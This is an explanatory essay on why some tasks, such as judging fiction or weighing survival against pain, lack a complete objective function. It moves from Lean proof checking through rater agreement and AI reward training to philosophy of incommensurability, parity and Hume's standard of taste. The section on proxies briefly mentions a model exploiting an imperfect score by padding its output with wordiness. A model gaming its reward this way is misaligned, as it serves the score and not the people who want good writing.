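# Human judgement as an evaluator where no complete objective function exists

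## Objective functions, proof checkers and judgement

If a mathematician writes a proof in a suitable formal language, a computer program can decide whether every step follows from the steps before it. There is no standard a machine can apply when an editor chooses between two short stories, a regulator asks whether a lending rule is fair, a patient weighs a longer life against a less painful one, or a parliament divides income between rich and poor. These decisions depend on human judgement, and philosophers and economists have long studied why. AI researchers have joined them more recently, because they train models on large collections of human judgements and need to know how much models can learn from them.

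### A proof and a short story

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had worked on with Claude, the company's AI model. Instead of an ordinary paper, he published 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of a proof (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). A day later the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the formal statement correctly expressed the hypothesis, that the code compiled, that it proved exactly that statement, and that several independent programs accepted the proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) logs 175,187 modules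 that compiled without error.

None of this required anyone to follow the argument. The proof was correct, but a week later Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, described it as almost unreadable.

Two submissions editors read each story sent to *SmokeLong Quarterly*, a magazine of very short fiction, and the story goes to the senior editors if at least one of them votes "maybe", according to *Meet the SmokeLong Submissions Editors* (Allen, 2026). Julia Strayer, one of the submissions editors, hopes for a strong voice, a character who behaves unusually, and a last line or scene that makes the whole story mean more than it seemed to. The magazine reads around 3,000 submissions a quarter and publishes eight. Its editors have "consistently declined to nail down an aesthetic", the publisher said in Chill Subs' *Q+A with Christopher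 Allen from SmokeLong Quarterly*.

A language model could also judge whether a story has a strong voice, which would add a third opinion to those of the first two readers. Unlike Lean's check of a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the model's verdict would not settle the question, because no procedure exists that could show it to be right.

### Scores, checks and proxies

An *objective function* is a rule that scores every possible outcome, with higher scores for better outcomes. A *checker* is a mechanical procedure that determines whether an output meets a given standard. Every checker yields a simple objective function that scores an output 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.

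Proof checkers are the purest example. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In practice a computer does the checking, and in Lean this is the job of a small trusted component called the kernel. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, explains that users should also run a proof through several outside checkers, because a bug in one program will probably not recur in the others. The short spike in newly found bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026 supports this precaution.

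Even here, a person has to judge whether the formal statement matches the intended theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning the language, gives two lines of code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem. They state that for all natural numbers a, b, c and every n of 3 or more, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still compiles it, and only a reader who knows what Fermat meant will notice the mistake. The Riemann proof carried less of this risk because experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib. The judgement that remains in formal mathematics is therefore small, and competent people rarely disagree about it.

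Fiction has mechanical tests too, but they cover only a small part of the standard. *Strange Horizons*, a magazine of speculative fiction, sets a firm limit of 5,000 words and takes only three file types. A program could enforce both rules, but not the magazine's request for "good speculative fiction" (Strange Horizons, 2026). A test that settles only some of what matters is a *partial check*. Steffen's *Diabolical Plots Lineup Announcement! (from July 2025 Window)* gives figures for another magazine. Of 1,797 submissions, the editors disqualified 7, rejected 1,731 over two rounds of reading and accepted 25. Even if a program could have caught all seven disqualified stories, people did nearly all the sorting.

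A *proxy* is a measurable quantity used in place of what someone cares about. A tired editor might favour writers with long lists of publications, since good writers tend to have them, but a dull story by a well-known author would then get through. Under SmokeLong Quarterly's *Guidelines*, editors read submissions anonymously, without the cover letter, so they can't use this proxy. Proxies become more dangerous when someone deliberately tries to score well on them. In AI training, the familiar example is length. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a paper on training models to write like experts, lists wordiness among the standard ways a model can exploit an imperfect score.

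### What "complete" requires

A *complete* objective function has to rank every case and include everything that matters to the evaluation. A rule can meet one of these requirements without meeting the other. Suppose a doctor is comparing two treatments for a serious illness, and only survival and pain matter. Patients on treatment A live 18 months, with pain of 8 on a ten-point scale. Patients on treatment B live 12 months, with pain of 2.

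The doctor might adopt a cautious rule that one treatment is better than another if patients live at least as long on it, suffer no more pain, and do better on at least one of the two. The rule leaves out nothing that matters, and few people would dispute its rankings. But it doesn't rank A against B, because patients live longer on A and suffer less pain on B. Strictly speaking, this means the rule isn't an objective function. An objective function would give each treatment a score, so it would have to rank one above the other or treat them as equal.

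Alternatively, the doctor could rank treatments by months of survival alone. Every case then has a rank, and A ranks first by six months. But the rule fails the other requirement because it ignores pain, and a patient who would rather have B can fairly object that pain matters too.

The obvious repair is to combine the two quantities into a single score equal to months of survival minus w times pain, where w is the weight given to pain. Treatment A then scores 18 − 8w and treatment B scores 12 − 2w, so A scores higher if w is below 1 and B scores higher if w is above 1. The formula includes both quantities and ranks every treatment, but the survival statistics and the pain chart do not determine w. Someone has to choose it, and that choice decides which treatment ranks first. There may be no correct w, a problem philosophers discuss as incommensurability, the lack of a common scale on which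 two values can be measured.

Completeness also depends on the question. Lean can check completely whether a text proves a given statement, but that is far from enough to determine whether the text is good mathematics. Mathematicians also want a proof to explain something, and Alpöge's did not do that for its first readers.

### Recording judgements and measuring agreement

Where no checker exists, the score comes from an *evaluator*, meaning the person, group or model whose verdict counts. Researchers usually collect verdicts as ratings or as comparisons. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used both with AI judges in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. For ratings, the judge gave each response a whole number from 0 to 9. Ratings take little work, since each item needs only one, but people use scales differently, so one reader may give a 7 to a response that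 another would give a 5.

A *pairwise comparison* avoids that trouble because the judge only has to decide which of two options is better. But it doesn't record how much better, and the number of possible pairs grows quickly with the number of options. *SmokeLong*'s 3,000 quarterly submissions would make 4,498,500 pairs. Liu and colleagues relied mainly on ratings because comparisons required far more computation during training.

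Either kind of verdict can be based on a *rubric*, a written list of criteria against which an evaluator scores an output. The idea comes from educational measurement, as Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubrics in AI. An analytic rubric has a separate mark for each dimension of quality, while an atomic one reduces every criterion to a yes-or-no question. The contest rules of SmokeLong Quarterly (2025) would be easy to turn into a rubric, since the magazine wants a solid narrative arc, "line-level art", and a theme that feels necessary and relevant. But a reader would still have to judge whether a theme feels necessary, and someone would have to decide how much weight each criterion gets. The rubric breaks one large judgement into several small ones, which makes it easier to see where two readers disagree, but it does not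 replace those judgements with mechanical checks.

How far do evaluators agree? The raw percentage misleads, because two people who toss coins will agree half the time. *Kappa* corrects for this. It is the agreement observed beyond chance, divided by the most that could have been observed beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two readers judge 100 pairs of stories, each picks the first text half the time, and they agree on 70 pairs. By chance, they would both pick the first text in a quarter of the pairs and both pick the second in another quarter, so chance agreement is 0.5. Kappa is then (0.7 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.4, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. A kappa of 0.4 can be pictured as the readers always agreeing on 40 of the pairs and guessing at random on the other 60, where they agree on 30 by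 chance.

The correction can be large. If each reader had picked the first text 80% of the time, chance agreement would be 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and the same 70 agreements would give a kappa of only about 0.06. For larger groups of raters, or for numerical scores, researchers often use a related measure called Krippendorff's alpha, which they interpret in much the same way.

### Noise and value conflict

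In the example with a kappa of 0.4, the two readers disagreed on 30 pairs. Some of those disagreements may be *noise*, variation in judgements that the judges would not defend. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) describes label noise as a mismatch between a rater's answer and what the rater really thinks, and lists fatigue, inattention and ambiguous instructions among its causes. Other disagreements may be *value conflict*, a clash between considerations that each deserve weight, which remains after the noise is removed. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) similarly distinguishes errors that better instructions could fix from disagreements that come from raters' own beliefs and experience.

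A disagreement between readers looks the same in the data whether it comes from careless reading or from different standards. Suppose one story in a pair is inventive but cold, and the other is conventional but moving. The first reader picks the inventive one and the second picks the moving one. The second reader may have skimmed the stories and would switch after reading them properly, or may think that fiction should move people and would make the same choice every time.

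Asking the same people twice can partly separate disagreement between judges from inconsistency within one judge. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), annotators scored ambiguous pictures twice, five months apart. The rank correlation between an annotator's old and new scores was 0.788, compared with 0.673 between different annotators (1 would mean identical orderings). People therefore agreed with themselves more than with each other, but a good part of the difference between two judges would have appeared if one judge had been asked twice.

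In *VariErr NLI* (2024), annotators decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and explained their answers. Agreement, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.35 at first, 0.50 after annotators reviewed their own answers, and 0.69 after they reviewed each other's. The first rise is the better estimate of noise, since annotators were withdrawing answers they would no longer defend. The second is harder to interpret, because colleagues can point out a mistake but can also outvote a defensible minority view.

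Asking a reader the same question again can also mislead. A reader who is drawn to both stories may choose differently on different days and seem careless, when in fact they are torn. Someone who has misunderstood the instructions may repeat the same error for months, which can be mistaken for conviction. Low agreement alone therefore does not prove that the data are bad, as *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement measures, also notes.

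### Why the matter became pressing in AI

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output and receives a score (the reward), and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) gets these scores from a checker. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic version, in which a program compares the model's final answer with a known correct one, or runs the model's code against a set of tests, and awards 1 or 0. The program can do this millions of times, applying the same standard each time.

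Mathematics and programming gained most from this method, and Zhang and colleagues found its success largely confined to them. They cite an OpenAI count in which writing makes up roughly a quarter of what people ask ChatGPT to do, but writing has no comparable source of reward. Models that train without a checker tend to produce fluent but low-quality text, according to *Aligning Autoresearch*. Even where a checker exists, it doesn't capture everything people want. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that verifiable rewards cover a narrow notion of quality and do not directly encode helpfulness, safety, tone or style.

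Because some tasks have no checkable answer, developers run two evaluation systems side by side. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on an openly released model, describes rule-based checkers for logic and code. For tasks without a checkable answer, it describes a reward model that compares each response with a fixed reference response. Such a model usually learns its standard from human choices.

Zhang and colleagues tried to use an automatic checker for open-ended tasks. They took pairs of responses with a recorded preference, asked the model which response was better, and had a program mark its answer. Across seven benchmarks of such tasks, their larger model scored an average of 3.29 points higher than it did with ordinary reward-model training. The program checks only whether the model's answer matches the recorded preference, so the judgement still comes from whoever gave that preference.

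This leaves three questions. Why do people judge in these domains instead of writing the standard down and applying it? Can a model learn the pattern in their judgements well enough to predict the next one? If it can, does the pattern remove the conflict between values, or does the conflict remain even when the predictions are accurate?

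## Why some tasks have no complete objective function

The usual case for relying on people in these domains is a short argument.

1. A checker needs criteria that someone has stated in advance.
2. For some tasks, no criteria that anyone can state capture the standard.
3. Where stated criteria give out, the only guide left is the response of people who are competent to judge or entitled to decide.
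4. So these tasks depend on human evaluation.

Most of the philosophical work concerns premise 2, but writers reach different conclusions about it. Some show only that nobody has managed to write the standard down, while others argue that there is no complete standard to write. The difference matters because someone might still find a standard that exists but hasn't been stated.

### Criteria stated in advance

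Lean fits premise 1 well. Its developers set the rules of inference before Alpöge's proof existed, and the kernel needed only those rules to check it.

A mechanical procedure counts as a checker only if someone can establish, without relying on people's verdicts, that it applies the right standard. Stated criteria are the usual way to do that. A program that reads handwritten postcodes does not meet this condition, even though it sorts mail with few errors. Its developers never wrote down what makes a 7 a 7, but trained it on thousands of labelled images. They could tell that it worked only by comparing its answers with labels that people had supplied.

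### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

Michael Polanyi gave a simple reason for thinking that stated criteria fall short. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". In his example, most people can pick out a friend's face from a thousand strangers, but hardly anyone can say how they do it. The editors of *SmokeLong*, who decline to define their aesthetic, may likewise recognise what they like without being able to describe it.

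Passport gates now match faces with photographs, and nobody had to put the skill of recognising faces into words first. Engineers could train and test those systems because there is a fact about whose face it is, whatever anyone's impression. Tacit knowledge explains why people can't write a standard down, but it leaves open whether a complete standard exists. Where one does, a machine may learn to apply it without anyone stating it.

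### Delicate vases

The British philosopher Frank Sibley argued in *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959) that no description in plain visual terms, however full, guarantees that a word such as "delicate" or "balanced" applies. Anyone with normal eyesight can confirm that a painting has kneeling figures in the foreground, but seeing that it lacks balance takes what Sibley called taste, meaning an ability to notice such qualities, not a personal liking.

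Trying to write a rule for delicacy shows the difficulty. A vase that is pale pink, gently curving and lightly mottled may well be delicate, but someone who has only that description can always doubt it. More detail does not remove the doubt, because the features typical of delicate things, such as slimness and pale colour, are also typical of insipid and anaemic ones, and a pale patch that makes one picture delicate can spoil another.

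Sibley argued that "delicate" differs even from other words that lack strict definitions. "Intelligent" has no fixed list of conditions, but being good at chess can only count in favour of calling someone intelligent, and with enough such facts nobody can deny that the word applies. An offer and an acceptance make a contract unless something such as fraud or duress defeats it. No set of facts like these is ever enough to establish that something is delicate. Rules can still exclude some descriptions. For example, a painting that consists of one or two bars of pale blue and pale grey on a fawn ground cannot be garish. An evaluator can therefore use such a rule to reject a candidate, but not to approve one.

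Sibley denied that the trouble comes from a shortage of words or from complexity. But his evidence is what competent speakers will infer from a description, which mostly tests whether people can state the conditions. He also held that aesthetic qualities ultimately depend on features anyone can see or hear. If so, two vases with the same visible features should be equally delicate. That means a function from visible features to delicacy exists in the mathematical sense, even if no critic could write it out.

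Sibley imagined a man without taste who works out rules by shrewd observation and often says the right thing. He thought this man could conclude only that an object was "very possibly delicate", since a slight change in the object might ruin his calculations. How often that would happen is an empirical question. Sibley treated the step from "delicate" to "good" as a separate problem, though he doubted that criteria govern it either.

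### Champions without a scoreboard

Two equally perceptive critics may also disagree about what counts as success. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, explained how such a disagreement could be reasonable and yet never end. He imagined a game like skittles in which each team bowls in its own style and the champions are whoever plays best, with no points or official judges. Some supporters care most about speed, others about direction, height, swerve or spin, though every bowler needs a little of each. At any moment one team has the largest and loudest following, and everyone may agree that this team is the "effective champions", but the other supporters still believe that their own side plays best and keep trying to win people over.

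Gallie thought that "work of art" and "democracy" both name achievements with several parts, which people can reasonably rank differently. Each side knows that others use the term differently and has some grasp of their criteria. New circumstances can also change what counts as success in ways that no one can predict. A bowling team that relies on speed may earn praise in good conditions for showing what speed bowling really is, and in bad conditions for showing what speed can do despite them. A rubric written in advance for good conditions may therefore have no criterion for the second achievement.

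One objection is that these people aren't disagreeing, because one team is trying to bowl fast, another is trying to bowl straight, and they use the word "champions" to mean different things. Gallie replied that every team has developed its style by imitating the same exemplar, a past team or tradition whose play they all accept as the way to play the game, but that they have weighted its features differently.

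That explains how the supporters can be arguing about the same thing, but it doesn't show that argument could never settle the matter. Gallie conceded in a footnote that experience might conceivably make one ordering of the parts more acceptable to everyone, though he thought changing circumstances made this unlikely. His claim that the dispute has no end is therefore closer to a forecast than a proof.

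### What a single score requires

The most far-reaching argument for premise 2 is about values themselves. The historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin argued in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) that ultimate ends such as liberty and equality can conflict, and that a society which gives up liberty for equality has still lost liberty, whatever it has gained. But conflict alone doesn't rule out a score. The formula that subtracts w times pain from months of survival combines two conflicting values and still ranks every pair of treatments. A pluralist who thinks no such formula could be right has to say which mathematical requirement fails.

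Economists have worked out what the requirements are. Write x ≽ y for "x is at least as good as y".

- *Completeness*: for any x and y, either x ≽ y or y ≽ x, or both.
- *Transitivity*: if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z.
- *Continuity*: if x is strictly better than y, then options close enough to x are strictly better than options close enough to y.

Gérard Debreu's 1954 representation theorem shows that a ranking that meets all three conditions, over a space such as all combinations of survival time and pain, has a utility function, meaning a function u for which u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x ≽ y. A finite list of options doesn't need continuity, because each option can be scored by the number of options it is at least as good as. Conversely, any ranking based on a numerical score is complete and transitive, because the ordering of numbers is. Someone who denies that a score can represent a ranking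 must therefore deny that the ranking meets at least one of the conditions, and for a finite pile of manuscripts they must deny completeness or transitivity.

The theorem guarantees only a ranking. An editor who always prefers the longer story satisfies every condition, with word count as u, but ignores nearly everything that matters in fiction.

Continuity matters least in practice. A doctor who always chooses longer survival and looks at pain only to break ties has a complete and transitive ranking, but if survival and pain can take any value on a continuous scale, no function represents it. Each length of survival would need its own range of scores, from high pain to low pain. These ranges could not overlap, so each would contain a different fraction, but there are more possible lengths of survival than fractions. A computer could still apply the doctor's rule. If survival is measured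 in whole days and pain in whole points from 0 to 10, the function 11 × days − pain gives the same order.

The philosophers Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin have also challenged transitivity, arguing that A can be better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, agree with most of the literature that the appearances in favour of transitivity are far more compelling. Majorities can rank options in such a circle, which is the difficulty behind Kenneth Arrow's theorem on voting. But for a single judge, the serious argument is about completeness.

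### The small-improvement argument

Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, described a person who could succeed either as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but they don't seem equally good either. If they were, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, and that seems wrong. Andersson and Hsieh (2025) recount the example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* and trace versions of the argument to the 1950s.

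The philosopher Ruth Chang named the small-improvement argument and gave it a standard form in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002). Let A be a career in corporate law, B a career in philosophy, and A+ the same legal career with $1,000 more in salary. Options are always compared in some stated respect, here goodness as a career. The argument rests on three judgements: A is neither better nor worse than B, A+ is better than A, and A+ is not better than B. It follows that A and B are not equally good either, so none of the three ordinary relations holds between them.

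No single score can reproduce these judgements. If A is neither better nor worse than B, then u(A) = u(B). If A+ is better than A, then u(A+) > u(A), so u(A+) > u(B), which ranks A+ above B. This holds for any function that outputs one number, whether it is a formula with one weight or a neural network with billions. With w set at 1, for example, the treatments from the earlier case (18 months with pain of 8, and 12 months with pain of 2) both score 10. One extra day of survival would make the longer treatment score higher, but few patients who found the choice agonising would feel that the extra day had settled it.

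Defenders of completeness can answer that one career is better, or that the two are equal, and that people just can't tell. Chang replied with a choice between two drinks. Someone tastes a sharp, full-bodied coffee and a soothing, fragrant tea and finds that neither tastes better. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea, but still not better than the coffee. This person doesn't seem to be missing any knowledge, since the question is only how the drinks taste to them.

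Chang extended the reply to cases where people lack this authority over the answer. An appointments committee reads everything that two philosophers, Aye and Bea, have written. After long, careful discussion, its members conclude that neither has shown more talent. Chang held that such a conclusion rests on positive evidence, and that anyone who calls it an error must explain why people make it so regularly.

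One candidate explanation is that judgement is coarse. A bathroom scale that shows whole kilograms may give the same reading for two people, even after one of them drinks a glass of water, although one of them is certainly heavier. A committee that cannot detect small differences would produce the same pattern of verdicts as one whose options truly cannot be ranked. The coffee and tea example is therefore stronger, though the choice matters less.

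### Parity

Raz held that options can't be compared if none of the three ordinary relations holds between them. Constantinescu (2011), in *Value Incomparability and Indeterminacy*, spells out this standard account, on which two things are incomparable in some respect if it is false that the first is better, false that it is worse and false that they are equally good. Chang thought this conclusion too quick and argued for a fourth relation, being *on a par*.

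Chang's example assumes that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was more creative than the other, and that they were not equally creative. She then imagines a long line of sculptors, from Michelangelo down to a hopeless one she named Talentlessi, each slightly worse than the last in one aspect of creativity. Mozart is clearly comparable with Talentlessi, because he is far more creative. A small change in one aspect seems too slight to make a comparable pair incomparable, so Mozart is also comparable with the next sculptor up the line, and so on up to Michelangelo. If Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, but none of the usual three relations (more, less or equally creative) holds between them, some other relation must.

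Chang accepted that a small change can make two incomparable items comparable when a rule generates the comparison. Suppose one state of affairs is better than another only if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. If two people have well-being of 10 and 9 in one state, and 9 and 10 in the other, the rule can't rank the states. If the first person's well-being in the second state rises from 9 to 10, the rule can rank that state as better. Her argument therefore covers only cases in which people weigh considerations against one another.

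Parity would leave room for justified choice where incomparability seems to rule it out, but it would not restore a single score. Chang concluded that preferring one option, preferring the other and being indifferent do not exhaust the reasonable attitudes, so it is unclear how standard utility functions could model these attitudes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz later proposed that two things are on a par if it is permissible to prefer either one to the other. On that account, two readers could choose different stories from the same pair without either making a mistake.

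### Hard comparisons as vague ones

Chang's line of sculptors resembles the puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet removing every grain leaves no heap. That puzzle arises because "heap" is vague. The economist and philosopher John Broome (1997) argued in *Is incommensurability vagueness?* that hard comparisons are vague in the same way.

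Broome compared Stonehenge with a line of churches, each slightly less impressive than the one before. St Peter's in Rome, at the top, is more impressive than Stonehenge, and a gospel chapel at the bottom is less impressive. For some churches in the middle, there is no clear answer. On Raz's view, it is false that these churches are more impressive than Stonehenge, and also false that they are less impressive. On Broome's view, both statements are neither true nor false.

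Broome's argument depends on what he called the collapsing principle. If it is false that y is more impressive than x, and not false that x is more impressive than y, then x is more impressive than y. Suppose Raz is right about the middle zone, and its upper edge is blurred, as one would expect. For a church on that edge, it is false that Stonehenge is more impressive, but not false that the church is. By the principle, the church is then more impressive, so it wasn't on a blurred edge. Raz's zone must therefore have perfectly sharp edges, which Broome found incredible.

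To support the principle, Broome imagined naming a suburb of Canberra after the greater of two Australians, Exe and Wye. If it is false that Wye is the greater, but not false that Exe is, the suburb should obviously be named after Exe. Critics have offered several counterexamples, and Broome admitted that the principle leaves his own view with a sharp boundary he found hard to believe. In *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, Rabinowicz (2009) doubts that vagueness rules out incommensurability and builds a formal model that allows both. In *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, Elson defends Broome's conclusion without the principle, arguing that vagueness explains most of what is puzzling about hard choices.

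This dispute matters less than one might expect to someone who wants an objective function. On the leading theory of vagueness, there are many acceptable ways to make a vague term precise, and a statement using the term is true only if it is true under all of them. If each way of making "better" precise gives a complete ranking, then there are many complete objective functions, and anyone who adopts one makes a choice that the meaning of "better" does not settle.

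Dorr and colleagues go further than Broome. They argue that completeness belongs to the logic of comparative words, just as transitivity does, so if two things can be assessed for goodness at all, one is at least as good as the other. One group of their arguments starts from the principle that anything good is better than anything that isn't. This implies that a good thing can never be incomparable with one that isn't good, however different the two are. Risberg and Carlsson's *In defense of value incomparability* (2024) replies to those arguments and defends the possibility of incomparable things. Even if Dorr and colleagues are right, they have shown that a ranking exists once the meaning of "good" is fixed, but not how to find it.

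### Scores for incomplete preferences

Incomplete preferences can still be modelled mathematically. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that if a person's preferences among gambles satisfy certain axioms, including completeness, the person ranks gambles by the expected value of a utility function. The game theorist Robert Aumann regarded completeness as perhaps the most questionable of these axioms, even as an ideal of rationality. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), he developed a parallel theory in which some pairs of gambles have no ranking.

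In Aumann's theory, if a person prefers x to y, then the utility u(x) is greater than u(y). But a higher utility doesn't imply a preference, because the function also assigns numbers to options that the person hasn't ranked against each other. For example, the doctor's cautious rule ranks one treatment above another only if it is no worse on survival or pain. For any positive w, months minus w times pain agrees with every ranking the rule makes, but it also ranks the 18-month treatment against the 12-month one, which the rule leaves unranked. In a correction two years later, Aumann (1964) reported that one of the paper's theorems was false as first stated but holds under stronger conditions, such as when a finite number of linear functions defines the preferences.

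A later approach keeps all the functions instead of choosing one. In *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved that a set of utility functions can represent an incomplete preference over gambles if the other standard axioms hold. One option is at least as good as another exactly when it scores at least as high on every function in the set. If the set contains months minus w times pain for every positive w, this gives the cautious rule again, because a treatment can score at least as high at every weight only if it is no worse on either months or pain.

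Narrowing the range of weights lets the set rank more pairs. Suppose a doctor is confident that w lies between 0.5 and 2. A treatment that gives 18 months with pain of 3 then scores higher than one that gives 12 months with pain of 2 at every weight in that range. The original pair remains unranked because the longer treatment scores higher at a weight of 0.5 (14 to 11) but lower at a weight of 2 (2 to 8). An incomplete standard can therefore settle many comparisons mechanically and identify those that require judgement.

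### A function that nobody has found

Value monists deny that there are many basic values. Jeremy Bentham held that only pleasure and the avoidance of pain are good in themselves, so liberty, equality and fine writing matter through the pleasure they bring. If he is right, conflicts between values are questions about amounts of one thing, and a complete score is at least conceivable.

But having only one value doesn't guarantee a complete ranking. Broome pointed out that "redder than" can be indeterminate, as when comparing a reddish purple with a reddish orange, even though redness presumably involves only one factor. The coffee and the tea both offer pleasure, but a monist would still have to show that such different pleasures lie on one scale, and then find a way to measure them.

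A more modest objection is that a complete objective function may exist even if nobody ever writes it down. Nothing in Polanyi or Sibley rules this out. Gallie gives a reason to doubt it, and the small-improvement argument does rule it out for the cases it covers, if the judgements it relies on are sound. Even if such a function exists, it can't serve as a checker while nobody can state it, so people would still have to judge, but only until someone found it and could show that it was the right one.

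### Evidence, response and authority

Premise 3, that only the response of competent or entitled people remains, is too strong. When two candidates for the Canberra suburb are equally great, Broome would probably toss a coin, and he thought a coin toss might also be right when the comparison has no determinate answer. A legislature could set the weight of pain against survival by statute, and a clerk could then rank every treatment by calculation. Neither method needs a fresh judgement in each case, but people still have to make an evaluation earlier, when they decide to adopt the coin toss or pass the statute.

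The premise also treats two qualifications, competence and entitlement, as one. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), distinguished three kinds of procedure that help to separate them. In his example of one kind, *perfect procedural justice*, one person cuts a cake and takes the last slice. Equal slices are fair by a standard independent of the procedure, and the procedure reliably produces them because the cutter gains nothing by cutting unevenly. A proof checker without bugs is similar, because the standard is independent of the procedure and the procedure is sure to apply it.

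A criminal trial is Rawls's example of *imperfect procedural justice*. The court should convict defendants only if they committed the crime, so the right result is independent of the procedure, but no set of rules guarantees it. The jurors' judgement is *evidence* of a fact that doesn't depend on what they decide. Competence is therefore what matters, and better evidence ought to change their minds. The committee that compares Aye and Bea is in the same position if there is a fact about who has shown more talent.

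A series of fair bets illustrates *pure procedural justice*. No independent standard determines how much money each gambler should end up with. If the bets were fair and the gamblers really made them, any final distribution is fair. A human judgement is similar when the person making it has the *authority* to decide. The eight stories in an issue of *SmokeLong* are there because its editors chose them, and a critic with better taste cannot change the selection. Gallie's "effective champions" hold their title in much the same way, through a result that everyone acknowledges, though many think it mistaken.

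The coffee and the tea don't fit exactly into Rawls's scheme. There is no fact about which tastes better to the drinker apart from the drinker's own response, so the judgement is part of what makes the verdict true. The drinker can still be wrong, though. In a footnote, Chang mentions the philosopher Jeff McMahan's worry that the memory of the coffee may have faded by the time one tastes the tea. A response can make a verdict true only if it occurs in reasonable conditions. Philosophers since Hume and Kant have argued over whether the responses of good critics similarly help make something beautiful.

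One judgement can play more than one of these roles. A jury's acquittal is evidence about what the defendant did, and it also has authority, so it stands even if the jury got the facts wrong. A patient who refuses an operation reports how bad the pain is, predicts how the recovery would go, and exercises a right to decide. Nobody else can settle how bad the pain is, though a surgeon may know better how the recovery would go.

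The role also determines what a disagreement means. If two jurors disagree about whether the defendant was at the scene, at least one is wrong. If two people disagree about whether coffee is better than tea, both can be right about their own taste. If two editors disagree about whether a story should get the last place in an issue, the magazine needs a rule about whose vote counts, even if neither editor has misjudged the story.

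## Literary quality

Editors who disagree about a story usually act as if the question is more than a matter of individual taste. They give reasons, reread the story, and sometimes admit that a colleague noticed something they had missed. If literary judgement does reflect more than individual taste, some people should be better at it than others. David Hume and Immanuel Kant gave the classic accounts of how this could be so, and modern data on readers can test parts of them.

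### Hume's true judges

In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), Hume observed that people hold two conflicting views of taste. They say that taste can't be wrong, because a feeling of pleasure doesn't refer to anything beyond itself. Yet they would laugh at anyone who ranked John Ogilby, a minor poet and translator, level with John Milton. Hume thought that ranking was as absurd as calling a molehill as high as Tenerife.

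Hume concluded that some people's feelings are better guides to literary quality than others'. A "true judge" has the good sense to see how the parts of a work serve its purpose and the delicacy to notice every ingredient, however faint. Practice sharpens both. A true judge has also compared many works, since someone who knows only crude ballads may think them splendid. The judge must be free from prejudice, including friendship or enmity towards the author. Hume wrote that the joint verdict of such judges is the true standard of taste.

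To illustrate delicacy of taste, Hume borrowed a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a cask. One finds it good apart from a hint of leather, and the other apart from a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong.

In Hume's story, two wine tasters who detect leather and iron are proved right when the cask is emptied and a key on a leather strap is found inside. A novel offers no such physical check. Hume thought general rules of composition, drawn from works that people have long admired, could serve the same purpose, because a critic who accepts a rule in a famous case can be shown that it also applies to a case where he felt nothing. Sibley later argued that no description guarantees an aesthetic verdict, which makes Hume's view hard to accept in full. The story also leaves the role of the judges' joint verdict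 unclear. The key was in the cask whether or not anyone tasted it, which suggests that good judges detect a quality that is already there. But if their verdict is itself the standard, their agreement is what makes the work good.

Hume thought readers could disagree without any of them being at fault, because they differ in temperament and in the customs and opinions of their time and country. Temperament changes with age, so a reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. He thought it was futile to look for a common standard in such cases, but he made an exception for morals, holding that a work is worse if it presents vicious conduct without disapproval. On this account, even a panel of true judges would sometimes disagree, so a kappa below 1 among expert readers wouldn't prove that any of them had judged badly.

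### The charge of circularity

Critics have long complained that Hume's account is circular, because good books are those that true judges approve of, and true judges can be recognised only by their approval of good books.

The philosopher Peter Kivy argued in *Hume's Standard of Taste: Breaking the Circle* (1967) that people can recognise some of Hume's marks of a good critic without first knowing which books are good. A critic can show good sense by following a difficult argument, and fairness by giving an enemy due credit. A blind tasting can test delicacy of palate, though it is less obvious what would test delicacy in reading. Practice is harder to separate from literary merit. Someone who has read a thousand dull thrillers has had plenty of practice, but if Hume's judge must have practised on good books, people need to know which books are good before they can identify the judge.

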